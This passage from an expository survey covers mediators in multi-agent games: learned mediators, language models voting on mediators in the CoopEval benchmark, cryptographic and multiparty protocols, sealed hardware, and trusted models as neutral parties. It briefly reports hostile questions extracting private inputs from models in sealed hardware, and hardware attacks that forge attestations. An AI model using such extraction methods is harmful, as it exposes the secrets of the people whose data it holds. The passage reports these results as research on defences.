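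The mediator must also know who has delegated. Suppose that, with probability $\varepsilon$, it mistakes a lone agent for one of a pair and cooperates. Delegating is then no longer weakly dominant, because an agent that delegates against a defector gets $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1. It is still an equilibrium as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/2, since an agent that stays out while the other delegates gets $1+2\varepsilon$, compared with 2 for delegating. If the other agent delegates with probability $q$ and otherwise defects, delegating pays when

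$$q\;\ge\;\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With an error rate of 10%, each agent needs to believe there is at least an 11% chance that the other will delegate before it delegates itself. Small errors therefore do little harm to agents that expect cooperation, but they can keep pessimistic agents from delegating.

Ivanov and colleagues ran their mediator centrally so that no agent could misreport whether it had delegated. They note that Monderer and Tennenholtz suggested cryptography might eventually replace the trusted centre.

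### Mediators trained by reinforcement learning

In the examples so far, someone worked out the mediator's rule by hand. In 2023, Ivanov and colleagues trained a neural network to find such a rule while the agents were learning. Each agent learned from its own rewards and had one extra action, delegating to the mediator. The mediator learned a policy for every possible group of delegating agents.

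Their simplest version, which they call naive, maximises the total reward of the agents that have delegated. This can drive agents away, so a second version adds two constraints:

- An agent that delegates should get at least as much on average as it would by staying out.
- An agent that stays out should get no more on average than it would by delegating.

The training procedure turns the constraints into weights. If $C$ is the set of agents that have delegated and $r_j$ is agent $j$'s reward, the mediator chooses agent $i$'s actions to maximise the long-run total of

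$$\sum_{j\in C} r_j\;+\;\lambda_i r_i\;-\;\sum_{j\notin C}\kappa_j r_j .$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ grows while agent $i$ would do better outside the group, and $\kappa_j$ grows while agent $j$ has nothing to gain by joining. The mediator estimates these comparisons with a second network, which predicts each agent's reward inside and outside the group.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive mediator was enough to produce cooperation. The agents cooperated less than 1% of the time without it, but when it was available, each delegated to it about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate almost always when both agents delegated.

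The second constraint matters once there are three agents. In the game with the doubling pot, a naive mediator contributes for any two agents that delegate, since each of them then gains 1/3. The third agent can stay out and collect 4/3 instead of the 1 it would get by joining. The constrained mediator should contribute for a pair only 75% of the time, which lowers the outsider's average payoff to 1. After training, it contributed 77% of the time. The table shows average rewards on a scale where 1 is the reward from full cooperation.

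| Agents | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

A mediator that never contributed when only two agents delegated to it would deter free-riding more strongly. But Ivanov and colleagues wanted incomplete groups to benefit too, partly because agents that learn by trial and error are unlikely to all delegate at once by chance.

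The first constraint matters when the highest total payoff comes at one agent's expense. In one variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second agent can give up its whole payoff so that the first gets 5, more than the total of 4 from mutual cooperation. The naive mediator made this sacrifice on the second agent's behalf, and the second agent stopped delegating. The best rule that both will accept is to choose between the sacrifice and mutual cooperation with equal probability. The second agent then gets 1 on average, the same as from mutual defection, and average welfare is 4.5. The constrained mediator learned a 40:60 mix, with welfare of about 4.35.

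Longer commitments also help. In a two-round game, the first agent loses 1 from mutual cooperation in the first round and gains 2 from it in the second, while mutual defection yields nothing. When agents could decide separately each round, the first agent delegated 1% of the time in the first round. When they had to delegate for both rounds or neither, it delegated 99% of the time. In a ten-round version of the three-agent pot game, requiring agents to commit for the whole game raised the constrained mediator's score from 0.478 to 0.986, and even the naive mediator reached 0.963.

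Ivanov and colleagues tested their mediators on small games whose best outcomes they already knew, and didn't compare the mediators with other methods. During training, the mediator had access to every agent's rewards, which real owners might not disclose. They left the case of agents departing as a coalition to future work, since the number of possible coalitions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

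### Language models that design their own mediator

Tewolde and colleagues were the first to test delegation mediators with language models, in the CoopEval benchmark. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, which they counted as separate models. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, there were three other games:

- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two agents each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that amount. Otherwise the one with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2.
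- In the public-goods game, three agents choose whether to contribute to a pot that grows by half and is then split equally.
- In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The models designed the mediators themselves. Each agent proposed a rule for what action the mediator would take on behalf of all delegating agents, depending on how many delegated. The agents then voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the rule with the most votes took effect, with ties broken at random. Finally, each agent chose whether to delegate to the mediator or act for itself.

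The agents proposed and voted in the same way on contracts, which attached payments to each action. For example, a contributor might receive 5 points from the others, and a free-rider might have to pay them 8. A contract took effect only if everyone signed. Tewolde and colleagues also tested repeated play with the same partner, and play with changing partners whose past actions the agents could see. In one version of this reputation condition, the agents could also see the histories of their partners' past partners.

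The next table gives average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The scores for individual games are rescaled from the published payoffs.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Traveler's Dilemma | Public goods | Trust | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, longer histories | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.227 | |
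| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.321 | |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts beat mediation overall, but nearly all of the difference came from the public-goods game. The two were close in the other three games, with mediation slightly ahead in the trust game. The public-goods game is the only one with three agents, so a mediator that requires every agent to take part fails if any of the three stays out.

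Unlike a mediator, contracts also need payments that the agents can make and someone can enforce. These payments can shift payoffs in ways that the original game does not allow. In the public-goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points under contracts, more than the 1.5 it would get if everyone contributed. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would get if nobody contributed, though the margin of error was very wide. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

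The last column of the table comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. With no arrangement in place, this switching eliminates the more cooperative models and lowers everyone's payoff. With mediation, it eliminates the models that fail to delegate, and cooperation becomes complete. No model learned anything during the simulation, so the perfect score comes from a change in which models were playing.

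### Good rules and poor delegators

Most of the proposed mediators were sound. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposals made delegation by everyone an equilibrium that led to cooperation. The rate was about 22 points lower in the other two games, mainly because of proposals from GPT-4o in both games, Qwen in one and GPT-5.2 in the other. An easy mistake is to have the mediator cooperate whether one agent delegates or both do. Delegating is then the same as cooperating unconditionally, so defecting is dominant again.

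The agents voted on the proposed mediators, so one good proposal was often enough. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70–90% of the time, though proposals for the public-goods game did so less often.

The weaker models, Qwen and GPT-4o, often failed at the final step of delegating, even to a well-designed mediator. Averaged over the four games, scores with mediation were 0.85 to 0.87 for the two Gemini versions and Claude, 0.76 for GPT-5.2, 0.58 for Qwen and 0.24 for GPT-4o. In some cases, GPT-4o worked out that delegating was dominant but still spread its choice over several actions to "stay unpredictable". It also wrote about exploring its options, which has no value in a game played once. A contract leaves less room for this mistake because, after everyone has signed, the agent faces an ordinary choice in which cooperating gives a higher payoff.

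A dominance proof therefore predicts an agent's behaviour only if the agent acts on it. That may matter less now that newer models have superseded all six, but the experiment does not show how stronger models would behave in harder settings. The games were short and had at most four actions. Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any one match. The mediators were also simpler than the theory allows. They had to take the same action for every agent that delegated, so they could not have sent one job to the slow server and nine to the fast one.

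Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these arrangements can support cooperation in equilibrium, although repetition and reputation do so only if the chance of further rounds is high enough. When agents see only their partner's own history, the proof gives a Nash equilibrium that may rest on threats no agent would want to carry out. Tewolde and colleagues also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement. The models mostly avoided it in this study, but they had just seen and voted on one another's proposals, so they may have known what to expect.

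This makes the lack of a direct-talk condition more important. Tewolde and colleagues left talk out because, in theory, it cannot resolve these dilemmas. But proposing a cooperative rule is itself a message, and language models have responded to messages that are worthless in theory. A useful control would have the agents propose mediators and vote on them, then play without one.

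## Replacing the mediator with direct talk

A mediator that recommends actions or collects reports only handles information, so the agents may be able to do the same work by talking to each other. The earlier proof that talk yields no more than an average of Nash equilibrium payoffs applies when every agent has seen the whole conversation. Groups of three or more can also talk in private pairs, and then no agent sees the whole conversation.

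### Splitting a secret among several agents

Suppose two players are about to play Chicken and want the welfare-maximising recommendations described earlier. Two other agents help them. All four know a list of four pairs of actions, in which "both yield" appears twice and each pair where only one player yields appears once.

1. The first helper shuffles the list and privately sends each player that player's own column, in the shuffled order.
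2. The second helper, who has not seen the shuffled list, picks a number from 1 to 4 at random and privately tells both players.
3. Each player takes the action at that position in its column.

A player's column contains "yield" three times and "push on" once. If the player lands on "yield", it cannot tell which of the three it has, and in one of them the other player pushes on. It therefore expects the other to yield with probability 2/3, as it would with a mediator. The first helper knows only the order and the second knows only the number, so neither learns the result.

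This version works only if the helpers are honest. If the first helper put both players' "push on" in the same position, the players would collide one time in four without warning. In a four-player protocol that Bárány published in 1992, each player receives the same messages from two players, so a single liar causes a mismatch.

Agents can handle private information with a more general method called secure multiparty computation. Suppose one of four agents wants to split its report, the number 4, into pieces. It picks a random slope, say 3, and computes $4+3x$ for $x=1,2,3,4$, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. This gives 7, 10, 2 and 5, one piece for each agent. A single piece is compatible with every possible report, but any two pieces determine the line and therefore the report. If the agents have split two reports this way, each can add its two pieces to get a piece of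 the sum, and nobody learns either report. Multiplying takes an extra exchange of messages.

The agents can build the mediator's whole rule out of such steps. They split their reports and some random numbers into pieces, apply the rule to the pieces, and send each agent the pieces of its own recommendation. If one of the four agents sends a false piece at the end, the three correct pieces still lie on one line, and any other line fits at most two of the four, so the receiver can find the correct line. With three agents, the receiver could not tell which two pieces were correct.

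### How many agents it takes

In *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, Bárány proved that four or more players can always draw a combination of actions so that each learns only its own part. They can therefore reach any correlated equilibrium by talking. Forges added a universal mechanism in 1990. According to *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018), the two results together cover games with private information.

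Three agents also need a way to punish a cheat. In 2003 Ben-Porath argued that they can replace the mediator if they can respond to cheating by switching to an equilibrium that is worse for everyone. The claim holds for Nash equilibrium, but Ben-Porath's protocol did not work because it ended after a fixed number of rounds. Abraham and colleagues prove that no protocol with a fixed limit can work for every three-agent game, since the threat of punishment fails at some point before the end. The agents can succeed with a conversation of random length, which has no upper limit but is short on average.

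These results use Nash equilibrium, which allows threats that nobody would carry out. Gerardi (2002) showed in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* that five or more agents can reach every correlated equilibrium without such threats, if the game's parameters are rational numbers. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) lowers the requirement to four agents. More generally, it shows that $n$ agents can replace a mediator in a sequential equilibrium that withstands coalitions of up to $k$ agents if $n>3k$.

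The 2023 proof depends on what agents believe when something unexpected happens. Each coalition assumes that the agents outside it have sent wrong messages only to the coalition's members and have been honest with one another. The coalition then expects the outsiders to follow the plan whatever it does, so it has no reason to depart from the plan either. *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) also covers the case of four agents, for essentially every correlated equilibrium, using a related notion of credible play.

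### Two agents with encryption

Two agents have no helpers, and each hears everything the other says. In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), Dodis, Halevi and Rabin use encryption in place of the helpers. One player, the Preparer, shuffles the list, and the other, the Chooser, picks a position. They need a form of encryption that lets anyone turn an encrypted message into a new encryption of the same message without being able to read it. In Chicken, the protocol works as follows:

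1. The Preparer shuffles the four pairs, encrypts all eight entries separately and sends them to the Chooser. It also proves that the encrypted list is a shuffle of the agreed one.
2. The Chooser picks a position at random. It re-encrypts the Preparer's entry there, so that the Preparer can't recognise it, and sends it back with a proof that it came from the list.
3. The Preparer decrypts this entry, which is its own recommendation.
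4. The Preparer reveals the Chooser's four entries in their shuffled order, along with the random numbers it used to encrypt them. The Chooser checks these against the encrypted list and reads the entry at the position it picked.

The two proofs don't reveal the order of the list or the chosen position. As with the helpers, a player that gets "yield" can't tell which of its three "yields" it got. The players can combine the steps so that the exchange takes only five messages.

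This is consistent with the earlier limit on what two agents can achieve by talking, because the proof of that limit assumes that each agent can work out from the conversation how the other is likely to play. A Chooser with unlimited computing power could do this by breaking the encryption and reading the Preparer's recommendation, but one with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of doing so. Dodis and colleagues therefore use a weaker notion of equilibrium, in which no agent limited to efficient computation can gain more than a negligible amount by departing from its strategy. If standard assumptions about encryption hold, two agents can then reach the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium.

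The players also need a punishment, because the Preparer learns its recommendation first and, if told to yield, might break off before step 4 and hope for something better. The players agree beforehand that if one of them breaks off or is caught cheating, the other will hold that player to the lowest payoff it can force. In Chicken, the Chooser would push on, leaving the Preparer with at most 2 instead of the 14/3 it expects from continuing. In any correlated equilibrium, an agent that has heard its recommendation has an expected payoff of at least this forced minimum, so it never gains by breaking off.

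The threat is credible in Chicken because a Preparer that expects the Chooser to push on will yield, and pushing on is the Chooser's best action when the Preparer yields. In other games, carrying out the punishment may hurt the punisher, which can make the threat empty. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen show in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* gives a variant of the protocol that avoids empty threats for some correlated equilibria.

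### Colluding and unpredictable agents

A plan for a larger group has to allow for several agents misbehaving at once. Halpern calls a plan $k$-resilient if no coalition of up to $k$ agents gains by departing from it, and $t$-immune if the agents that keep to it are no worse off when up to $t$ others do something else, whether those others are faulty, are malicious or have unusual goals. In one of Halpern's examples, every agent gets 2 if all of them stay at a bargaining table. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition of any size gains by leaving, but a single agent that leaves anyway reduces everyone else's payoff to 0.

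In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern identified conditions under which $n$ agents can replace a mediator whose plan meets both requirements. If $n>3k+3t$, the agents can always do so within a fixed number of rounds, without knowing one another's payoffs. When $n>2k+3t$, they can do so if they know the payoffs and have a punishment strategy, meaning actions that make every agent worse off than under the plan even if $k+t$ agents don't take part.

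The final step of the computation, in which an agent receives the pieces of its recommendation, shows where both numbers come from. To prevent $k+t$ agents from reading a secret together, the group splits it with a polynomial of degree $k+t$ instead of a line. It then takes $k+t+1$ correct pieces to determine the secret. Since up to $k+t$ of the $n$ pieces may be false, the receiver looks for a polynomial that fits at least $n-(k+t)$ of them. At least $n-2(k+t)$ of those pieces are correct, so the receiver finds the right polynomial if

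$$n-2(k+t)>k+t,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad n>3k+3t.$$

With a punishment, the receiver must still correct false pieces from the $t$ unpredictable agents, but it only has to detect a lie by the colluders. It accepts a polynomial that fits at least $n-t$ pieces, and otherwise the agents carry out the punishment. At least $n-t-(k+t)$ of the fitting pieces are correct, and the same reasoning gives

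$$n-k-2t>k+t,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>2k+3t.$$

The next table applies these and three more thresholds to ten agents. "Small error" means the agents reproduce the mediator's plan only approximately. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted way to check which encryption key belongs to which agent.

| What the agents have | Condition | Most colluders if no agent is unpredictable | If one is | If two are |
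|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels only | $n>3k+3t$ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Also a punishment and known payoffs | $n>2k+3t$ | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A way to broadcast to everyone; small error | $n>2k+2t$ | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Encryption; small error | $n>k+3t$ | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Encryption and a public-key infrastructure; small error | $n>k+t$ | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Encryption helps ten agents much more than a punishment does. A punishment lets them withstand one more colluder if at most one agent is unpredictable, but makes no difference if two are.

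Abraham and colleagues prove that none of these thresholds can be lowered for all games, although particular games may need fewer agents. Their proofs draw on a classic problem in computer science, in which soldiers must agree whether to attack even though some are traitors. If there are only a general and two soldiers, one soldier may hear "attack" from the general and "the general told me to retreat" from the other soldier, and be unable to tell which of them is lying.

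The thresholds also apply only if the mediator's plan is already resilient and immune. Halpern notes that many games have no such plan, and replacing the mediator with talk doesn't create one.

### Messages that arrive late

The discussion so far has assumed that every message arrives before the next round begins. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, calls this synchrony and notes that game theorists nearly always assume it. On a real network, messages can take an unpredictable time to arrive, so other agents can't tell whether an agent is silent or its message is late. Agents can also exploit timing. For example, in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a seller who sees a high bid arrive can quickly insert a fake bid just below it.

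In *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2018) look for strategies that remain in equilibrium however the network delays messages, as long as every message eventually arrives. Without further conditions, this requires $n>4k+4t$, so ten agents can withstand only two misbehaving agents in total instead of three. If the agents accept a small error, $n>3k+3t$ is enough again. For a sequential equilibrium with coalitions of up to $k$, the 2023 result requires $n>4k$.

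Agents must also settle what happens if one of them waits forever for a message. The game can prescribe a default move, or each agent can leave instructions, like a will, for an executor to carry out. With such instructions, a punishment lowers the threshold to $n>3k+4t$, because an agent can order its executor to punish the others if a message never comes. A default move lowers the threshold in the same way only if the move is a punishment.

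### What talk costs and what it cannot do

Suppose a mediator would need $N$ rounds of messages and a rule with $c$ successive layers of additions and multiplications. According to Abraham and colleagues, $n$ agents that replace it under the $3k+3t$ condition need time proportional to $nNc$. With ten agents, two rounds and 50 layers, $nNc$ is 1,000, although the actual time also depends on a constant. Each pair of agents also needs a private channel, so ten agents need 45 channels and a hundred need 4,950. In some two-agent games, the expected time must depend on the payoffs, even with encryption and a punishment.

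Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their protocols shift trust from the mediator to private channels and, in some cases, to the public-key infrastructure. They argue that the protocols may still suit a setting like the internet, where groups form too quickly to find and hire a mediator they all trust.

The agents could instead keep a mediator but give it less to do. *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* (Lehrer and Sorin, 1997) studies an arrangement in which each agent sends the mediator a private message, and the mediator makes a public announcement determined by those messages. Each agent then chooses its action based on the announcement and its own message. The mediator makes no random choices and sends no private recommendations. Lehrer had earlier shown that, with no time limit, agents can reach any correlated equilibrium this way in games without private information.

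However long or well encrypted the conversation, each agent still chooses its own action afterwards. Dodis and colleagues point out that cryptography cannot enforce honest behaviour here, because an agent caught cheating can still choose whichever action benefits it most. Talk can therefore replace a mediator that recommends actions or collects reports, but not one that acts for the agents. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, talk cannot match the welfare that a delegation mediator achieves. To match it, the agents need binding commitments and someone or something to enforce them.

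### Sealed hardware

A program can enforce some commitments if no participant can tamper with it. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that encrypts a program's memory and keeps even the machine's operator from reading or changing it. To show an agent which program is running, the chip signs a fingerprint of the code together with a random number the agent just sent. This attestation lets every agent check that the mediator follows the announced rule. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection now extends to the graphics processors that run large models, including the data in their memory.

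*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a use of the sealed environment that goes beyond talk. An inventor doesn't want to reveal an idea before being paid, and a buyer doesn't want to pay before seeing it. Each sends an AI agent into the environment, where the agents can examine the invention and negotiate. If they agree, the environment releases the invention and the payment commitment together, so neither side can take what it wants and then refuse to deliver its part. Otherwise it deletes everything, so the buyer learns nothing.

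This protection has serious weaknesses. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Current Intel servers always encrypt identical data at the same address in the same way, which let them extract the key for signing attestations from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date security. They could then forge attestations for any program, and they passed Nvidia's check while running work with no protection. They expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has said that a microcode update can't fix the encryption.

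The attack requires physical access, so machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes. But other attacks use only software, such as the one in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which extracts the secret behind attestation from an earlier generation of AMD server chips. A sealed mediator should therefore not run on a machine that one of the participants controls. Even if it runs elsewhere, the agents have to trust the chip's maker and the data centre.

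### A machine-learning model as the neutral party

Drawing recommendations for Chicken takes only a few lines of code. Agents can inspect this code and run it in sealed hardware, or replace it with the encryption protocol. These methods are less suitable when the mediator has to understand text. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using a machine-learning model as the neutral party in such cases. The participants agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the model's inputs and outputs. For example, two research groups could submit descriptions of their projects and learn only whether they are competing.

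The model must keep nothing from one use to the next, and information must flow only along fixed paths that the participants can check. Participants must also be able to trust the model and rely on it to do the task well. Shumailov and colleagues say that these conditions can each be met only partly, and that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical proofs. Full attestation also restricts participants to models with public weights, and an attacker can study such a model at leisure to find inputs that mislead it.

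In a small test, Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly judged whether colourings of random graphs followed the rules only 35% of the time. That model is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Gemini did better at writing code for the check, which suggests using models to write programs for well-defined tasks and relying on their own judgement only for the rest.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built the first working version, with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in sealed hardware. The hardware keeps outsiders from reading the inputs, but the model can still reveal them in its answers. Without further defences, hostile questions extracted sensitive information word for word in 49–100% of cases, depending on the model and the task. Duddu and He trained the models to resist such questions and had a second model check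 each answer and rewrite it if necessary. These defences cut leaks to 5% or less, even for indirect questions and paraphrased answers.

The check added 8.6 seconds to an answer that normally took 2 or 3, and if the second model had to rewrite the answer, that added another 29.4. This is slow, but much faster than running a 7-billion-parameter model under encryption, which takes about five minutes per token (a word or part of one). The true leakage may also be higher than measured, because Duddu and He counted only information that an automatic detector had already marked as sensitive.

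In Chicken, if one agent learned the other's recommendation 5% of the time and exploited it, welfare would fall only from 10.5 to about 10.4. A single leak would do more damage if it exposed a trade secret or the highest price an owner would pay.

Participants could lie even to a perfectly discreet and capable model. A research group could submit a project it isn't working on, to find out whether its rival is. The truthfulness conditions for a communication equilibrium therefore apply to a trusted model as to any other mediator that collects reports.

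## Manipulation by agents, by coalitions and by the mediator

To choose a rule under which agents do best by being honest, a designer has to make assumptions about the agents' payoffs and beliefs. If those assumptions are wrong, agents can gain by lying.

Under the noisy rule for a sender with a bias of 0.3, an honest sender switches from a low report to a high one at a state of 2/15. If the bias is really 0.4, the sender prefers the high recommendation from a state of 1/30 upwards, so it exaggerates in a tenth of all states. Agents may also misreport when the mediator has wrong beliefs about how many of them are strong. In the conflict where only 0.6 of the value survives a fight, the mediator that mixed its proposals to weak pairs assumed that 20% of agents are strong. If the agents know that the true figure is 30%, a strong agent expects 0.51 from honesty and about 0.52 from claiming to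 be weak.

Even a correct rule works only if the agents see that honesty is in their interest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two language models in the same auction, where honesty is the best strategy whatever the others do. The theory described one model's behaviour almost perfectly but hardly fit the other's.

### Limiting what one report can change

A mediator can do without the agents' beliefs if no single report changes much of what it tells the others. Ordinary mediators lack this property, as Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, show with a large group choosing between the beach and the mountains. If a share $p$ of the group goes to the beach, the payoffs are:

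| | At the beach | In the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Beach lover | $10p$ | $5(1-p)$ |
| Mountain lover | $5p$ | $10(1-p)$ |

Every agent wants company, so "all to the beach" and "all to the mountains" are both equilibria. Suppose the mediator sends everyone to the beach if beach lovers are in the minority, and to the mountains otherwise. If mountain lovers have a majority of one, any of them can reverse the majority by claiming to love the beach, which raises its own payoff from 5 to 10. This rule perversely favours the minority, but the problem is general. When a mediator uses a linear program to find the best equilibrium, a small change in the reports can change the solution completely.

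The remedy is joint differential privacy. Let $B$ be any set of recommendations that the agents other than $i$ might receive. For any two reports $t_i$ and $t_i'$ by agent $i$, and any reports by the others, the mediator's rule must satisfy

$$\Pr[B\mid t_i,t_{-i}]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[B\mid t_i',t_{-i}]+\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0$, a false report can raise a probability of 40% to at most about 42%. The condition does not cover agent $i$'s own recommendation, which may depend on its report as much as necessary. For example, a navigation service has to send each driver to the right destination.

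Kearns and colleagues use this condition to limit the gain from lying. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and $U$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the mediator recommends an approximate Nash equilibrium for the reported types, in which no agent can gain more than $\eta$ by disobeying. Let $V$ be agent $i$'s payoff from its best reply to the others' actions.

1. If agent $i$ is honest and obeys, it gets at least the average of $V$, minus $\eta$.
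2. If it lies, the others' recommendations shift only slightly, so the average of $V$ rises by at most $U(\varepsilon+\delta)$.
3. However it uses its own recommendation after lying, it can't get more than this new average.
4. The chance that the mediator fails to find an equilibrium adds at most $U\beta$.

Together these steps give

$$\text{gain from lying or disobeying}\;\le\;\eta+U(\varepsilon+\delta+\beta).$$

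With $U=1$, $\eta=0.02$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and negligible $\delta$ and $\beta$, the gain is at most 0.07. The argument doesn't depend on the agents' beliefs about one another's types, so the mediator needn't know how common each type is, but it does need to know each type's payoffs.

To achieve a small $\varepsilon$, the mediator adds noise to its calculations. When drivers choose routes, for example, it can simulate each driver switching to the best route in turn, based on slightly wrong counts of the traffic on each road. The noise makes the recommended equilibrium less exact, so $\eta$ rises as $\varepsilon$ falls. In a large group where each agent has only a small effect on any other, a little noise is enough to hide one agent. In the construction that Kearns and colleagues use for general games of this kind, $\eta$ is roughly $C/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$ for $n$ agents, where $C$ depends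 mainly on the number of actions. The designer then chooses $\varepsilon$ to minimise

$$\varepsilon+\frac{C}{\varepsilon\sqrt n},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\sqrt C}{n^{1/4}}\quad\text{and a total of}\quad \frac{2\sqrt C}{n^{1/4}} .$$

The bound therefore shrinks as the group grows, but halving it takes about 16 times as many agents. The bound for route choice shrinks at the same rate. With two roads, and ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, it is roughly 0.5 for 10,000 drivers and 0.2 for a million, on a scale where each road's cost is between 0 and 1. This may be good enough for a city's traffic, but the bound gives no useful guarantee for five agents negotiating a contract.

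The first step of the proof also requires a Nash equilibrium, because in a correlated equilibrium an agent's recommendation contains information about what the others will do, and the agent can lie to get a more informative one. In an example from Kearns and colleagues, the mediator tosses a coin to send agent 1 to the beach or the mountains. Agent 2 gets 1/2 for going to the beach. If it is sociable, it also gets 1 for being where agent 1 is, and if it is solitary, it gets 1 for being elsewhere. The mediator sends a sociable agent 2 to the beach and a solitary one wherever agent 1 isn't. Agent 1's recommendation does not depend on agent 2's report, so the privacy is perfect. Yet a sociable agent 2 expects 1 if it is honest and 5/4 if it claims to be solitary and then does the opposite of what the mediator recommends, because it then always meets agent 1.

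For large games in general, Kearns and colleagues therefore assume a "strong" mediator, which can verify types. They leave open whether a "weak" mediator can do as well outside congestion games.

In direct talk, no mediator blurs a false claim before listeners hear it, but they know who made it and can remember. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) had language models negotiate repeatedly in a group where one party secretly preferred no agreement. Agents that kept an explicit record of trust identified that party within a few games, but did not always use this knowledge to reach better agreements. Agents that report confidentially to a mediator can't check up on each other this way, so the mediator has to keep the record.

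### Agents that pool their recommendations

The equilibrium conditions for a mediator consider one agent's departure at a time. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) uses a game in which checking single departures is not enough. Three agents each choose heads or tails. If all three match, agents 1 and 2 get 1 each and agent 3 loses 2. Otherwise agents 1 and 2 lose 1 each and agent 3 gets 2.

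Suppose a mediator picks one of these four rows with equal probability and privately tells each agent its own entry:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | Tails | Tails |
| Heads | Heads | Tails |
| Heads | Tails | Heads |
| Tails | Heads | Heads |

An agent that hears "heads" knows that the other two will differ, so its own choice makes no difference. An agent that hears "tails" knows that the other two will match, on heads or tails with equal probability, so it also expects no gain from disobeying. The rule is therefore a correlated equilibrium, in which agents 1 and 2 each lose 1/2 on average and agent 3 gains 1.

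Agents 1 and 2 can work out what agent 3 heard by comparing their recommendations, though neither could do so alone. If their recommendations match, agent 3 heard "tails", and if they differ, agent 3 heard "heads". The two can then copy agent 3 every time, so they get 1 each and agent 3 loses two units a round.

Moreno and Wooders describe a rule that is safe against this. The mediator tosses one coin to choose a shared recommendation for agents 1 and 2, and a separate coin for agent 3. Each agent's expected payoff is 0, and agents 1 and 2 learn nothing about agent 3 by sharing their recommendations. None of the game's Nash equilibria is as stable, because in each, agents 1 and 2 can gain by switching together. In *An Experimental Study of Communication and Cooperation in Noncooperative Games* (Moreno and Wooders, 1995), people talked freely before playing the game. The players coordinated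 their choices, and statistical tests rejected Nash equilibrium as an explanation. The coalition-proof equilibrium explained the results once the analysis allowed for errors.

To define that equilibrium, imagine that the recommendations arrive in sealed envelopes. A coalition can hand its unopened envelopes to a second mediator, which reads them and sends each member a new recommendation. The definition then has three parts:

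- Any departure by a single agent is self-enforcing.
- A larger coalition's departure is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing departure that makes all of that group better off.
- A distribution of recommendations is a coalition-proof correlated equilibrium if no coalition, including the whole group, has a self-enforcing departure that makes all its members better off.

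In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is coalition-proof. Both agents would gain by agreeing to cooperate, but each would then defect, so the agreement is not self-enforcing. The $k$-resilience test is stricter because it counts a coalition's gain whether or not the members would keep to their new plan. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* applies this test to coalitions whose members pool their recommendations.

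In Chicken, coalition-proofness rules out Aumann's distribution, which puts 1/3 on each of three pairs of actions and gives each agent 5. Before hearing their recommendations, both agents would prefer the distribution that gives each of them 5.25, and neither would then depart from it. This kind of manipulation benefits both agents, though not necessarily anyone else.

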